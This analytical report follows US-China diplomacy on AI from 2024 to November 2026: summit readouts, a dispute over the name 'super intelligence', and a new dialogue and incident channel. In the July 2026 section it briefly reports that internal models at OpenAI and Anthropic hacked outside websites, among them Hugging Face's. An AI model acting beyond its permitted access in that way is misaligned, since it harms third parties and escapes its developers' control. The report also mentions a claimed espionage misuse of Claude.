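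The statement also avoided the subjects on which the two sides disagreed most, so Xi could agree to it and still complain at the same meeting about America's "small yard, high fences" policy, the Biden administration's name for strict controls on a narrow range of technology. The statement did not restrict the size of either country's nuclear arsenal, and a text that dealt with warhead numbers would have been much harder for Beijing to accept. RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), which had suggested human control of nuclear weapons as the next topic after Geneva, cited estimates that China had about 500 warheads, up from 350 in 2021, against 3,708 for the United States.

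Even so, the sentence took more than a year to negotiate, as Sullivan (2026) recalled in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*. He attributes this to Chinese suspicion of American proposals for reducing risk and to Russia, which had opposed similar language in international bodies. By agreeing with Washington, Beijing would openly depart from Moscow's position. A negotiation that long must have begun by about the time of the Woodside summit, so the single session in Geneva cannot fully explain the result.

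Two months before Lima, China had declined to endorse the Blueprint for Action on military AI in Seoul, which contained a similar point about nuclear weapons. A reporter asked Sullivan what had changed, and the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) records his answer: "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today." The forum may explain the change. The Blueprint was a long text from a conference outside the UN, while in Lima Xi accepted a single sentence as the American president's equal.

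Sullivan helped to negotiate the statement and so has an interest in its reputation, but his case for it is fairly modest. He argued that it was dangerous in the long term for two nuclear powers with advanced AI to be unable to agree on anything in this area, and that they had to start somewhere. The Lima statement is good evidence that Beijing and Washington can agree on a principle, but it provides little evidence about whether they could agree to limit something that either of them wants to build.

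### The second session that never took place

In August 2024, Sullivan met Wang near Beijing. The Chinese account, *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024), reports that they agreed to hold a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time". The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024) mentions next steps on AI safety and risk, but not a second round. No second round had taken place when Biden left office in January 2025, and neither government seems to have said publicly why.

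The approaching election probably contributed. Chinese officials had little reason to make concessions to an administration that might soon leave office, and RSIS had warned in May that Trump might suspend the talks. In Lima, Sullivan said he had received no assurances from Trump's team about any of the agreements. He later told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged the new officials to continue the dialogue, but that they took a "far more laissez-faire" view and did not seem very interested. This is Sullivan's account alone, but it fits what the Trump administration said about AI in its first months.

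But the election does not explain why AI made less progress than other subjects from the same summit. At Woodside, Biden and Xi also restored high-level military communication and set up a working group on illegal drugs. In the year before the two presidents met again in Lima, their governments held one session on AI. Over the same period they held defence policy talks, maritime safety meetings and contacts between regional commanders, and China put controls on 55 synthetic drugs and the chemicals used to make them.

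Officials only had to reopen existing military channels, and the drug negotiators had specific substances to ban. The AI delegations had no earlier forum and no agreed task, and they came to Geneva wanting to discuss different things. The presidents' agreement started the talks but did not define their purpose or commit officials to a schedule of further meetings.

People who studied or took part in the first attempt have since suggested narrower agendas. Singer wanted the two governments to focus on testing models for extreme risks, and to reject any trade of chips for safety promises. Remler, writing with Jacob Stokes, argued for talks on military AI (Stokes and Remler 2026). They thought Washington would benefit even if China walked out, because Beijing would then look like the obstacle. The R Street Institute was more worried about who would attend. It had criticised China for sending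 diplomats to Geneva, and made the same objection when the Trump administration proposed that its Treasury secretary lead the next round.

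## Busan and Beijing: AI returns to the leaders' agenda, October 2025 to August 2026

The two countries' presidents next met almost a year after the Lima meeting. Trump and Xi held talks in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, mainly to calm a trade war. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) listed Chinese promises on fentanyl, rare earths and soybeans, and American promises on tariffs, but did not mention AI.

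Xi mentioned AI only in passing. According to *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump in Busan* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he saw "good potential" for the two countries to work together on illegal immigration, telecom fraud, money laundering, AI and infectious diseases. The ministry recorded no American reply, and Xi's remark could equally have been about business or safety.

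On the flight home, Trump said that China would discuss chip purchases with Nvidia while Washington acted as "the referee", according to the transcript in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Speaks to Reporters on Board Air Force One, 10.30.25* (2025). He rated the meeting 12 out of 10 and did not mention AI risks or rules. Nothing on the public record shows that the two presidents discussed AI governance in Busan, but they agreed to a one-year trade truce and an exchange of visits, which gave them later opportunities to discuss it.

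### What Mythos changed

Trump planned to visit Beijing in March 2026 but postponed the trip because of the war with Iran (Talcott, 2026, *Trump trip to China to focus on Iran, AI, and trade*). The delay mattered for AI because a March summit would have taken place before Anthropic said, in April, that its Mythos model had found thousands of major vulnerabilities in operating systems and other software. Banks and governments hurried to strengthen their defences, and Bessent, as quoted by Fudan University, called Mythos "a step change in the power of one large language model".

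Anthropic gave no Chinese organizations early access to Mythos. Laurie Chen of Reuters reported concern that attackers could use the model to break into Chinese software and financial systems, while Chinese companies could not use it to find their own weaknesses first. The market research firm IDC China warned of a "generational gap" in AI defences between China and the West. Semafor, citing the New York Times, reported that Anthropic also refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

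Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Chinese officials at first treated Mythos as American hype, or as a pretext for denying China access. By her account, they later began to worry that American companies would build powerful hacking tools and keep them from China, leaving Chinese telecom networks and infrastructure exposed. Lee thought this gave Beijing a real reason to want agreed practices on misuse and crisis communication.

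Washington had a similar worry about the future. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), which supported putting AI on the agenda, expected Chinese models to have comparable abilities soon. The American government had also begun to expand its testing of new models before release, so its officials had a policy of their own to discuss.

American officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm over Mythos in Washington and Beijing had led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*). Sullivan, who had found Trump's incoming team uninterested in AI talks, said this had "all changed in the past few weeks".

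The timing supports the officials' account, since the administration had let the dialogue lapse for more than a year and returned to it within weeks of the Mythos announcement. But Mythos was probably not the only cause. In Busan, Xi had already suggested cooperation on AI, and the two governments were preparing a summit anyway. Lee attributed the momentum "at least partly" to Mythos.

### What officials said before the visit

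On 6 May the Wall Street Journal reported that both governments were considering putting AI on the summit's agenda. The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI* summarizes the plan as regular meetings on unexpected behaviour in AI models, autonomous weapons, and attacks by non-state actors using open-source tools. Of these topics, unexpected behaviour is the closest to loss of control. Officials later described a narrower agenda in public.

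The Treasury was already leading preparations for the trip, as Brookings' *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* noted, so Bessent also led on AI. A source told Chen that Beijing had proposed a formal dialogue between Bessent and Liao Min, China's vice finance minister. Expectations were low, partly because neither ministry specializes in AI. One practical advantage of the arrangement was that the two countries' trade teams were already talking regularly.

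In public, officials were more cautious. When a reporter asked about the plan on 7 May, the Chinese foreign ministry said it had "no information available at this time", according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*. On 10 May an American official said only that the leaders' meeting was a chance to "open up a conversation" and see whether to establish a channel on AI. Trump said he would remind Xi that the United States was ahead, according to Reuters' *US China weigh launch of official discussions on AI*. Three days later two American officials told Chen that Trump would put AI at the forefront of the talks, which would be a first, but that substantive commitments were unlikely.

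Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) pointed out that restraint would be hard to negotiate because each government would be asking the other to limit something it was doing itself. The NSA was testing Mythos, and in November 2025 Anthropic had accused Beijing of using the company's Claude model in an espionage campaign against about 30 organizations. Melanie Hart, a former State Department official now at the Atlantic Council, still favoured talks but said that China had used the Biden-era sessions mainly to gather information. She would judge whether a new dialogue was serious by whether China sent technical experts.

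### AI in the written accounts

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Two days after he left, the White House published the results in the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). The Chinese government published more. *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, covers the formal talks on 14 May, and the ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds a Private Meeting* (2026) covers the second day of talks. Foreign Minister Wang Yi then explained the results at length in *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026).

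| Subject | White House fact sheet | Chinese readouts and Wang's briefing |
|---|---|---|
| AI risks or guardrails | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Talks between officials on AI | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| AI chips and American controls on them | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| New bodies | Board of Trade and Board of Investment | The same two boards |
| Fields for wider exchanges | No general list | Diplomacy, the military, trade, health, agriculture, tourism, contacts between the two peoples, and law enforcement |
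| Nuclear weapons | Iran and North Korea | Negotiations on Iran's nuclear programme |

Neither government mentioned AI in its main written accounts of the summit. Xi's list of promising fields in Busan had included AI, but the Chinese list in May did not. Yet officials had prepared to discuss AI, and both sides later said the presidents had done so. The omission of a subject from a readout is therefore weak evidence that it did not come up.

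Neither government explained why the fact sheet left out AI. The White House may have had little to report. It addressed the fact sheet to "American Workers, Farmers, and Industry" and filled it with purchases, such as 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion of farm products a year. A dialogue on AI that had not been scheduled would have fitted poorly in that list.

### What Trump, Bessent and Beijing said aloud

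Bessent gave the most detailed American account in a CNBC interview recorded during the summit. "The two AI superpowers are going to start talking," he said. He said the two countries would set up a "protocol" on how to proceed, particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors (The Star, *Bessent to CNBC*, 2026). He also considered it "of utmost importance" to keep the American lead, and thought that lead was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026).

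Trump was vaguer. On the flight home he told reporters that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails", according to the transcript in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Speaks to Reporters On Board Air Force One, 5.15.26* (2026). When a reporter asked which ones, he answered, "The standard guardrails that we talk about all the time." Asked whether they would cover biological, nuclear and cyber risks, he said, "Could be." He did not say that he and Xi had agreed to anything specific. He also contradicted himself about Nvidia's H200 chips, saying in a single answer that the subject had not come up and that it had.

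The Chinese foreign ministry did not at first confirm any results on AI. On 15 May a Japanese reporter asked its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, whether the talks had produced any. Guo replied that all parties should promote the "open and inclusive development of AI for good and for all", according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on May 15, 2026* (2026). He gave equally general answers about Boeing aircraft and American oil, so this was not necessarily a denial. CGTN (2026), China's state broadcaster for foreign audiences, reported that on 18 May Guo answered a question about the White House fact sheet by speaking of plans for dialogue in various fields, including diplomacy and trade.

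The confirmation came on 19 May, when Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered a question about AI from the state broadcaster CCTV. He said that the presidents had held "constructive exchanges on AI" and agreed to start a dialogue on it between the two governments (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026*, 2026). Guo described the purpose as promoting AI's development and improving its governance, and did not mention guardrails or non-state actors.

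Both governments had now said they would talk, but they described the talks differently. Bessent wanted a protocol against misuse by outsiders. Guo spoke of development and governance in general, which would allow China to raise complaints about chip controls. Neither Trump nor Guo mentioned the emergency channel that officials had discussed before the trip.

Fudan University observed that Bessent's emphasis on non-state actors moved the discussion away from military rivalry and towards an enemy both governments could accept, such as a criminal group attacking the financial system. But it left out what the two governments do to each other. Trump told reporters that when he raised Chinese cyberattacks, Xi brought up American ones. Trump added, "What they do, we do too." A protocol on non-state actors would also not cover loss of control of AI systems.

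Even the shared aim of keeping powerful models from criminals could cause trouble for China, because it would mean holding back some open-weight releases. Fudan University noted that Bessent also said Washington would put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into AI models and then "roll those out to the world". That plan would be hard to reconcile with a protocol written jointly with Beijing.

### Progress, or a maintenance check

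Brookings called the dialogue a significant result that had received too little attention. It reasoned that the two governments had restarted official contact on AI risks, and that the June executive order on testing new models gave American negotiators something to present. Fudan University also saw modest progress, because AI had become a subject of regular diplomacy between the two countries, but acknowledged that the results fell short of what the press had led people to expect.

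In *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, Andrew Harding (2026) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, described the summit as a "maintenance check" that preserved the trade truce and changed nothing fundamental. He did not list an AI dialogue among its results, but he took his list from the White House fact sheet and Wang's briefing, neither of which mentions AI. The omission is therefore not separate evidence that the dialogue was unimportant.

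In the DigiChina collection, the sociologist Junmin Wang judged the summit "almost unfruitful" on science and technology because it produced no major breakthrough, only a few loosely related trade deals. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute thought the summit showed how much the two countries still needed a real dialogue on frontier AI. He suggested letting China benefit from defensive uses of models like Mythos, so that efforts to protect critical infrastructure would not exclude such a large country. Liu noted that the new Board of Trade covers only "non-sensitive" goods, which appears to exclude AI, so the boards that the White House called the "cornerstone" of the agreement would not make up for a weak AI dialogue.

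Others doubted that talking to Beijing would help. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former Biden official, accepted that the risk of AI-designed biological weapons would eventually require cooperation. But he saw little willingness in China to make and keep strong commitments on AI safety, AFP reported before the summit. In the Senate, opinion did not follow party lines. James Lankford, a Republican, supported talks because the two countries lead in AI and both face threats from it. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, thought talks would probably lead to theft of American intellectual property. Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to a dialogue but wanted details first, according to Semafor.

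Diplomatically, the Beijing agreement added little to Woodside. It was just as vague, and the governments were slower to confirm it. The Chinese foreign ministry took four days, and the White House left the subject out of its fact sheet. The agreement was important because a US administration that had shown little interest in AI talks now said it wanted them.

### A summer of uncertain plans

On 21 July, more than two months after the summit, Quartz (2026) reported that the governments were planning AI talks for September, led by Bessent, but had not settled the dates, participants or agenda. Quartz cited a Reuters report that relied on five anonymous sources.

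That month OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their internal models had hacked outside websites, including one belonging to the AI company Hugging Face. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning American think tank, argued in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that these incidents made loss of control an urgent subject for the talks. But when Bessent previewed the agenda at a G20 finance meeting in late August, he still emphasized keeping powerful models from non-state actors. Washington also suggested that American and Chinese AI companies "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. The Center for American Progress thought this was no longer enough.

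Around the same time, CCTV published a post that many observers read as China's terms for the talks. CCTV set two conditions: the United States should separate genuine security threats from ordinary technological competition, and show that any rules it proposed also bound its own companies. CCTV singled out Anthropic and asked why Washington did not first investigate such companies and require them to undergo outside audits. It also raised the possibility of joint testing, and perhaps regulation, of capabilities that could cause serious harm.

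The Center for American Progress considered the second condition mostly met. State attorneys general were investigating OpenAI, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from 2028. That gives Washington too much credit, because states took those actions while the federal government was still keeping its own rules for AI companies private. The first condition would be harder to settle, because the two governments disagree about which side of that line chip controls fall on.

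Reports differed on whether the AI talks would happen. The Center for American Progress described them as planned for September but mentioned a recent report denying that they would take place. On 10 September a column in Jewish World Review said only that the dialogue "could come this month". The reports may have differed partly because the form of the talks was unclear. Officials discussed AI in September within their trade consultations, so someone could have denied that there would be a separate AI meeting and still expected the subject to come up.

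Bessent had ruled out an AI pause as a possible subject. "We can't pause," he said at a public event on 8 September. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

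## The Washington summit of September 2026

Less than two weeks after Bessent ruled out a pause, he met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York to prepare for Xi's state visit. Their teams talked over the weekend of 19 and 20 September. Trust was low because on 8 September American security agencies had accused Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, or training their models on the outputs of American ones. A Xinhua report carried by China Daily called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive. In diplomatic language, "candid" usually means that the two sides disagreed openly.

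The United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The proposal implied that each government would have a duty to tell the other about such incidents. Axios was writing about an AI hotline by 22 September, so the idea was public before the presidents met.

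The New York talks were probably also the first session of the new dialogue. When the two governments announced the dialogue a few days later, both gave a date for the "next exchange", which implies that they had already held one. At the White House, Xi also spoke of continuing the AI dialogue rather than starting it.

### What Trump and Xi said on 24 September

A few hours before the formal talks began on Thursday 24 September, Trump said in a post quoted by The News International that he wanted to leave Super Intelligence "exactly where it is", and claimed that China agreed. He was ruling out new rules on AI before discussing it with the only other government whose companies could match America's. That left the two presidents able to agree on ways of talking to each other, but not on much that would bind a developer.

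Xi's remarks that morning do not fit Trump's description of the Chinese position. According to Sputnik's Chinese-language service, Xi told Trump that both countries were major AI powers and that they competed but had even more room to cooperate. He said each should develop its own strengths instead of guarding against the other. He also said the two governments could continue to discuss the risks and benefits of AI and work together to prevent its misuse. Xi said people had to keep control of the technology and that it should serve human progress.

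Xi wanted a principle of human control, joint work against misuse and, in the remark about guarding against each other, probably looser American restrictions on technology, so Trump was wrong to say that China wanted no change. But Xi did not propose a rule that would limit what Chinese or American companies could build, and Trump was not asking for limits on AI development either.

Xi was also less specific than in Shanghai in July, when he had called for measures to prevent loss of control. In Sputnik's account of the White House talks, he named misuse as the danger to prevent and mentioned human control only as a general principle. Trump could probably have accepted that principle without conceding much, but neither government included it in what it later published about the AI agreement.

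Sputnik also reported that Trump told Xi that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking and cooperate more. Sputnik's account is in the style of a Chinese official readout, so it is better evidence of what Beijing wanted on record than of Trump's exact words. Ten days earlier, Trump had called the idea that AI would destroy the world a hoax. The two statements are compatible, because Trump could want to talk to Xi about AI and also want to leave companies alone.

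### The texts of 25 and 26 September

On Friday Trump and Xi had tea at the White House, where Trump told reporters that they had "made great strides". Neither government had published a list of results when the visit ended that day. The White House posted its fact sheet at 11:29 p.m. Washington time. Beijing did not comment immediately, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), a Manila Times report.

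Xinhua's Chinese-language service published a list of eight outcomes a little over four hours after the fact sheet appeared. After the Beijing summit in May, China's confirmation had taken four days. An English news flash about the AI dialogue followed, then the full list in English, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). China's cabinet, the State Council, also put the AI passage on its English website, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

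The table compares the passages on AI.

| Subject | White House fact sheet | Chinese list of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | "AI" in English, *rengong zhineng* (artificial intelligence) in Chinese; no agreement on a name |
| Talks | The "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which the two countries have established | The "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", which the two sides agree to establish |
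| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | A communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI incidents |
| Human control | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Limits on development, common tests, definitions | None | None |

In English the two passages are almost identical apart from the name. Both governments wrote of exchanging views "on risks and benefits" and of a "bilateral communication channel", and both put the points in the same order. Officials had most likely negotiated the sentences together, perhaps starting in New York. Xinhua's English editors published later and could have borrowed American phrases, but this is less likely because the Chinese-language text also has the same points in the same order.

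The phrase "risks and benefits" suited both sides because "risks" covered Bessent's concern about non-state actors and "benefits" left room for China's complaints about access to chips. Each government could therefore tell its own public that the dialogue would cover its main concern.

The two accounts also give slightly different dates. Xinhua said the next session would be in November. The White House's "by November" could mean either no later than that month or before it began. Sputnik told its Chinese readers that the exchange would happen before November. A mid-November session would fit both the Chinese and American accounts only if "by November" includes the month itself.

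### Whether Beijing accepted the name

None of the Chinese accounts of the outcomes confirms that Xi agreed to the name "super intelligence". The seventh item on Xinhua's Chinese list covers AI and uses only *rengong zhineng* ("artificial intelligence"). The list includes neither *chaoji zhineng* ("super intelligence") nor an agreement about terminology, though it is detailed enough to include the loan of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the first English report, also announced an "AI dialogue" without mentioning that Washington had given it another name.

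*China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), which Xinhua published eleven minutes after the full English list, reported the foreign ministry's comment that it respected the American choice of name. In the more revealing Chinese text, which the party journal Qiushi republished the next day, a reporter noted that the Americans had used *chaoji zhineng* ("super intelligence") instead of *rengong zhineng* ("artificial intelligence") in describing the results of the visit. The spokesperson replied that China respected the American *tifa* ("formulation").

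A *tifa* is a set phrasing, and Chinese officials often use the word for approved political wording. By calling "super intelligence" the American *tifa*, the spokesperson treated it as another government's wording rather than a shared term. The spokesperson then said that AI technology was still developing and that all parties could discuss it further and "seek consensus". Seeking consensus on the name would have been unnecessary if Xi had already agreed to it. However, the call for consensus could refer to AI in general, and it leaves Beijing free to adopt a new term later.

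Chinese officials and state media continued to use the term "AI". On 28 September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the talks an intergovernmental dialogue on *rengong zhineng* ("artificial intelligence"), Sputnik reported. On 1 October, a commentary by the state news site China Economic Net, *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* ("Jointly promoting the healthy and orderly development of global AI", 2026), praised the dialogue at length and used the same term throughout.

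Beijing therefore neither confirmed nor denied the agreement on the name. Xi may have said something polite in the meeting that the Americans took as consent, or the White House may have treated his silence as agreement. A public denial would have embarrassed Trump the day after he hosted Xi in Washington, and the ministry's answer avoided that without changing any Chinese document. Trump ordered his government to use the new name four days after the White House announced that Xi had accepted it.

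The difference has little practical effect for now, because Washington defines SI as broadly as AI. If Washington adopted a narrower definition, American officials could argue that the channel covered only the most capable systems, while the Chinese text would still cover all AI.

### What the governments agreed to do

The two governments agreed to a dialogue with one scheduled session and to a channel for incidents. These are the third and fourth steps on the ladder of outcomes. They did not agree on a shared principle, the second step, although Xi had offered one that morning. The Chinese list also omits the sentence from Lima about human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

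The channel is also vaguer than the Americans had proposed in New York, where they asked for alerts about incidents that threatened national security. The final texts mention only "communication", which does not by itself oblige either government to send a warning, and they set no threshold for how serious an incident must be. This wording is easier to accept because neither government has promised to admit a failure. Berkowitz also found it unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Officials still had to settle how the channel would work.

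The two countries' armed forces separately agreed, according to Xinhua, to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. CBS News described this as speeding up existing work. Xinhua's sentence about the memorandum does not mention AI and comes after the eight numbered outcomes. The memorandum could still matter for AI, because officers would first have to treat a drone strike or automated cyberattack on the wrong target as a military crisis, and might learn only later that a machine had made the error. Two lines of communication can help in such a case only if the people at each end know which one to use.

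The governments did not agree to limit the training or release of any model, to test models by a common method, or to define a frontier model. They also did not name the officials who would lead the dialogue. The presidents may still have discussed these subjects, since the foreign ministry said they had discussed AI in depth. But limits were unlikely given what Bessent and Trump had said beforehand.

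Both governments soon set out limits to the dialogue. By 28 September Kratsios had written on X that Washington was committed to dialogue on super intelligence but that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan added that the United States had also asked the G20 not to govern AI. On the Chinese side, a foreign journalist asked Guo whether China was changing its position, because the new arrangement looked American. The journalist said that China had long favoured broad, multilateral rules, including ethical guidelines and human control, while the Americans preferred a narrow approach of safety and warnings between particular parties.

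Guo did not accept the journalist's suggestion. He repeated that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, and said China was "at the same time" willing to communicate with the United States through the dialogue. He also called the dialogue an important way to promote AI that benefits everyone. The journalist had a point about the channel, which originated in an American proposal. But the dialogue's broad purpose is closer to what Guo had described in May than to Bessent's protocol against non-state actors, so each side got one part of the agreement in roughly the form it wanted.

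Kratsios's and Guo's limits are compatible for now, because two governments can exchange views without making rules for other countries. The limits would conflict if the dialogue produced something useful, such as a shared method for testing models. Chinese officials would probably want to take it to the UN, and American officials have said they would not follow them there.

### A main result, or a minor one

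Brokers gave Chinese investors the most enthusiastic assessment. In October the financial site CFi.CN published *中美高层互访定调稳定 中美AI对话机制落地* ("High-level visits set a tone of stability as the China–US AI dialogue takes shape", 2026), a digest of brokers' research. The brokers called the dialogue the summit's greatest substantive progress. They did not expect it to end the technological rivalry, but they thought it would give companies some warning of new rules on chips, computing power and large models, which would help Chinese AI stocks. Neither government's text on the dialogue mentions chips, so that benefit is speculative. Brokers also have a reason to be optimistic, since they earn money when people buy shares.

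China Economic Net called the dialogue a "completely new, regular platform" for managing safety risks, but Biden and Xi had already agreed on government talks about AI in 2023, and only one session of the new dialogue was scheduled. The commentary also applied Xi's phrase about guarding against each other to barriers in technology and trade. Readers in Washington could reasonably conclude that Beijing would raise export controls in the dialogue, as it had in Geneva.

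The Manila Times report judged the visit "marked more by pomp than substance" and the summit short on breakthroughs. CBS News also found no major breakthroughs, though it cited analysts who valued the new working groups because they could stop disputes from escalating. The commercial results were easier to measure than the results of an exchange of views, which can take place as promised and achieve nothing. China agreed to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028, and each country would lower tariffs on $30 billion of the other's goods.

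The order of the Chinese list may also indicate how much priority AI received. The first outcome is the formula of "respect, fairness, and reciprocity" for the whole relationship, which Wang Qi (2026), in *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit*, called critical to the relationship's development. AI comes seventh, just before the item on pandas. But diplomats do not always list results by importance, and Xinhua issued a separate urgent flash on the AI dialogue. Foreign editors gave it even more prominence, with both CBS News and The New Indian Express, in *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), putting the channel in their headlines.

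The brokers' ranking is defensible if judged by what the summit added. Much of the trade package continued existing arrangements. The Board of Trade dated from May, and the two sides extended an earlier set of trade terms. The panda loan and joint drug investigations were also familiar forms of cooperation. But no earlier summit had produced an incident channel for AI, and the dialogue now had a deadline, which the Woodside agreement had lacked. Both governments also confirmed the same arrangements within hours, whereas their accounts had differed after Geneva and Beijing.

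The agreement was, however, a small step towards governing AI. It did not require any laboratory in either country to change anything, so a company about to release a dangerous model on 23 September could still have released it on 27 September. But each government had now publicly promised to set up a way to call the other afterwards.

The summit may have mattered most because it gave officials a deadline. After the May agreement, they did not settle a date or an agenda for AI talks over the summer, and worked out the main elements only in the days before Xi arrived. Both presidents said they intended to attend the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen and the G20 in Miami later in the year. That left officials less than two months to turn the September statements into a working dialogue before Trump and Xi were due to meet again.

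## The Shenzhen summit of November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, eight weeks after the Washington summit. They were in Shenzhen for the annual leaders' meeting of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies, and also held a three-way summit there with Russia's president, Vladimir Putin. Before the trip, American officials said the talks with Xi would focus on carrying out the previous year's trade agreement (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*). A risk analyst saw room for an AI security hotline, though in September the two governments had already announced a channel for AI incidents.

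### What the presidents told APEC

Xi spoke to business executives on 18 November, a few hours before Trump landed, and asked the region's economies to coordinate more closely on AI and the digital economy. At the APEC gathering he also called these technologies "the engines of innovation-driven growth", and urged members to let data move more easily across borders and to use AI to upgrade their industries. He promised $20 million for APEC cooperation, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). In press accounts, these remarks are almost entirely about growth, and Xi raised safety later, in the meeting with Trump.

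Trump addressed the other leaders on 19 November. He called super intelligence (SI) "almost completely good", but said it had "some bad elements" that people had to manage very carefully. He then said the United States opposed and would not allow "any form of robust regulation" or anything else that would "control and stifle SI". He did not announce a new order, propose a law or name a rule he wanted to remove.

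Trump did not explain who should manage the bad elements if governments are not to regulate robustly. In September he had said the companies themselves should. The Shenzhen speech is consistent with that answer and much like his September speech to the UN.

Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasted Trump's warning against regulation with Xi's desire to keep AI under human control. The two leaders did emphasize different things that day, but Xi did not ask APEC to restrict AI, and his advice to use more of it was close to Trump's own policy.

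### The APEC leaders' declaration

The leaders adopted a joint text on 19 November. Xinhua's *2026 APEC Leaders' Shenzhen Outlook* (2026) calls it the Shenzhen Outlook. APEC (2026) lists a "Leaders' Declaration" for the year, presumably the same text under its usual name.

The Chinese version, in TMTPost's *2026年亚太经合组织领导人深圳展望* (2026), mentions AI twice in its section on innovation. The leaders encourage each economy to deal with risks such as data leaks, online fraud and the malicious use of AI. They also express appreciation for APEC's work on new technologies, including its AI Initiative for 2026 to 2030.

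Most of the section is about spreading technology. The leaders support "people-centred" innovation and the responsible use of digital and emerging technologies across the economy. They want better public services, affordable tools for small firms, more investment in infrastructure and strong protection of intellectual property. In a later passage, they support reliable and affordable energy for these technologies. They also adopted a companion text on jobs, Xinhua's *APEC Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity* (2026).

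The innovation section does not mention frontier models, safety testing or human control. The only AI danger it mentions is misuse, which officials from both countries had already identified as a shared concern in September. Each economy is to handle misuse domestically, and the leaders describe APEC cooperation as voluntary and non-binding. Trump could therefore join the consensus on the same day he promised to block robust regulation.

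### What Beijing recorded

Trump and Xi held their own meeting that afternoon. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's readout, Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination, guard against the safety risks of AI, and ensure that it always remains under human control. The AI remarks came at the end of a long passage on Taiwan, trade, drugs, illegal migration and telecom fraud.

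The sentence is a little stronger than what Xi said in Washington. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's September readout presented human control as a general principle, but in November Xi said the two countries should ensure it together. But the November readout mentions neither the AI dialogue nor the incident channel, whereas in September Xi had mentioned the dialogue and an exchange of views on risks and benefits.

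In the Chinese-language readout, Trump also calls for more cooperation on farm products, energy and *chaoji zhineng*, or "super intelligence". In September, Chinese officials had used the ordinary word for AI, *rengong zhineng*, when reporting Trump's remarks about the technology. They now used his preferred term, but only when reporting what he said, and kept *rengong zhineng* in Xi's sentence. This is consistent with the foreign ministry earlier treating the name as an American one, so it is not good evidence that Beijing has adopted it or begun to discuss machines more intelligent than people.

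If the readout is accurate, Trump described AI as a field for business, alongside soybeans and oil, while Xi described it as a danger. English-language readers would have missed this contrast because Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) includes Xi's sentence on human control but omits Trump's on super intelligence.

The White House does not seem to have published a fact sheet on the meeting like those of May and September. The American account comes from separate television interviews with Trump and Bessent. The table compares the claims about AI.

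| Claim | Who reported it | The other government's account |
|---|---|---|
| The two countries should ensure that AI stays under human control | Beijing, as Xi's view | Bessent described a narrower agreement about military AI |
| The two countries should cooperate more on "super intelligence" | Beijing, as Trump's view | Trump said both leaders had a strong interest in the subject |
| It is good to have guardrails | Trump, as a shared view | Not in the Chinese readout |
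| A person must be involved in major military decisions that use AI | Bessent, as an agreement | Not in the Chinese readout |

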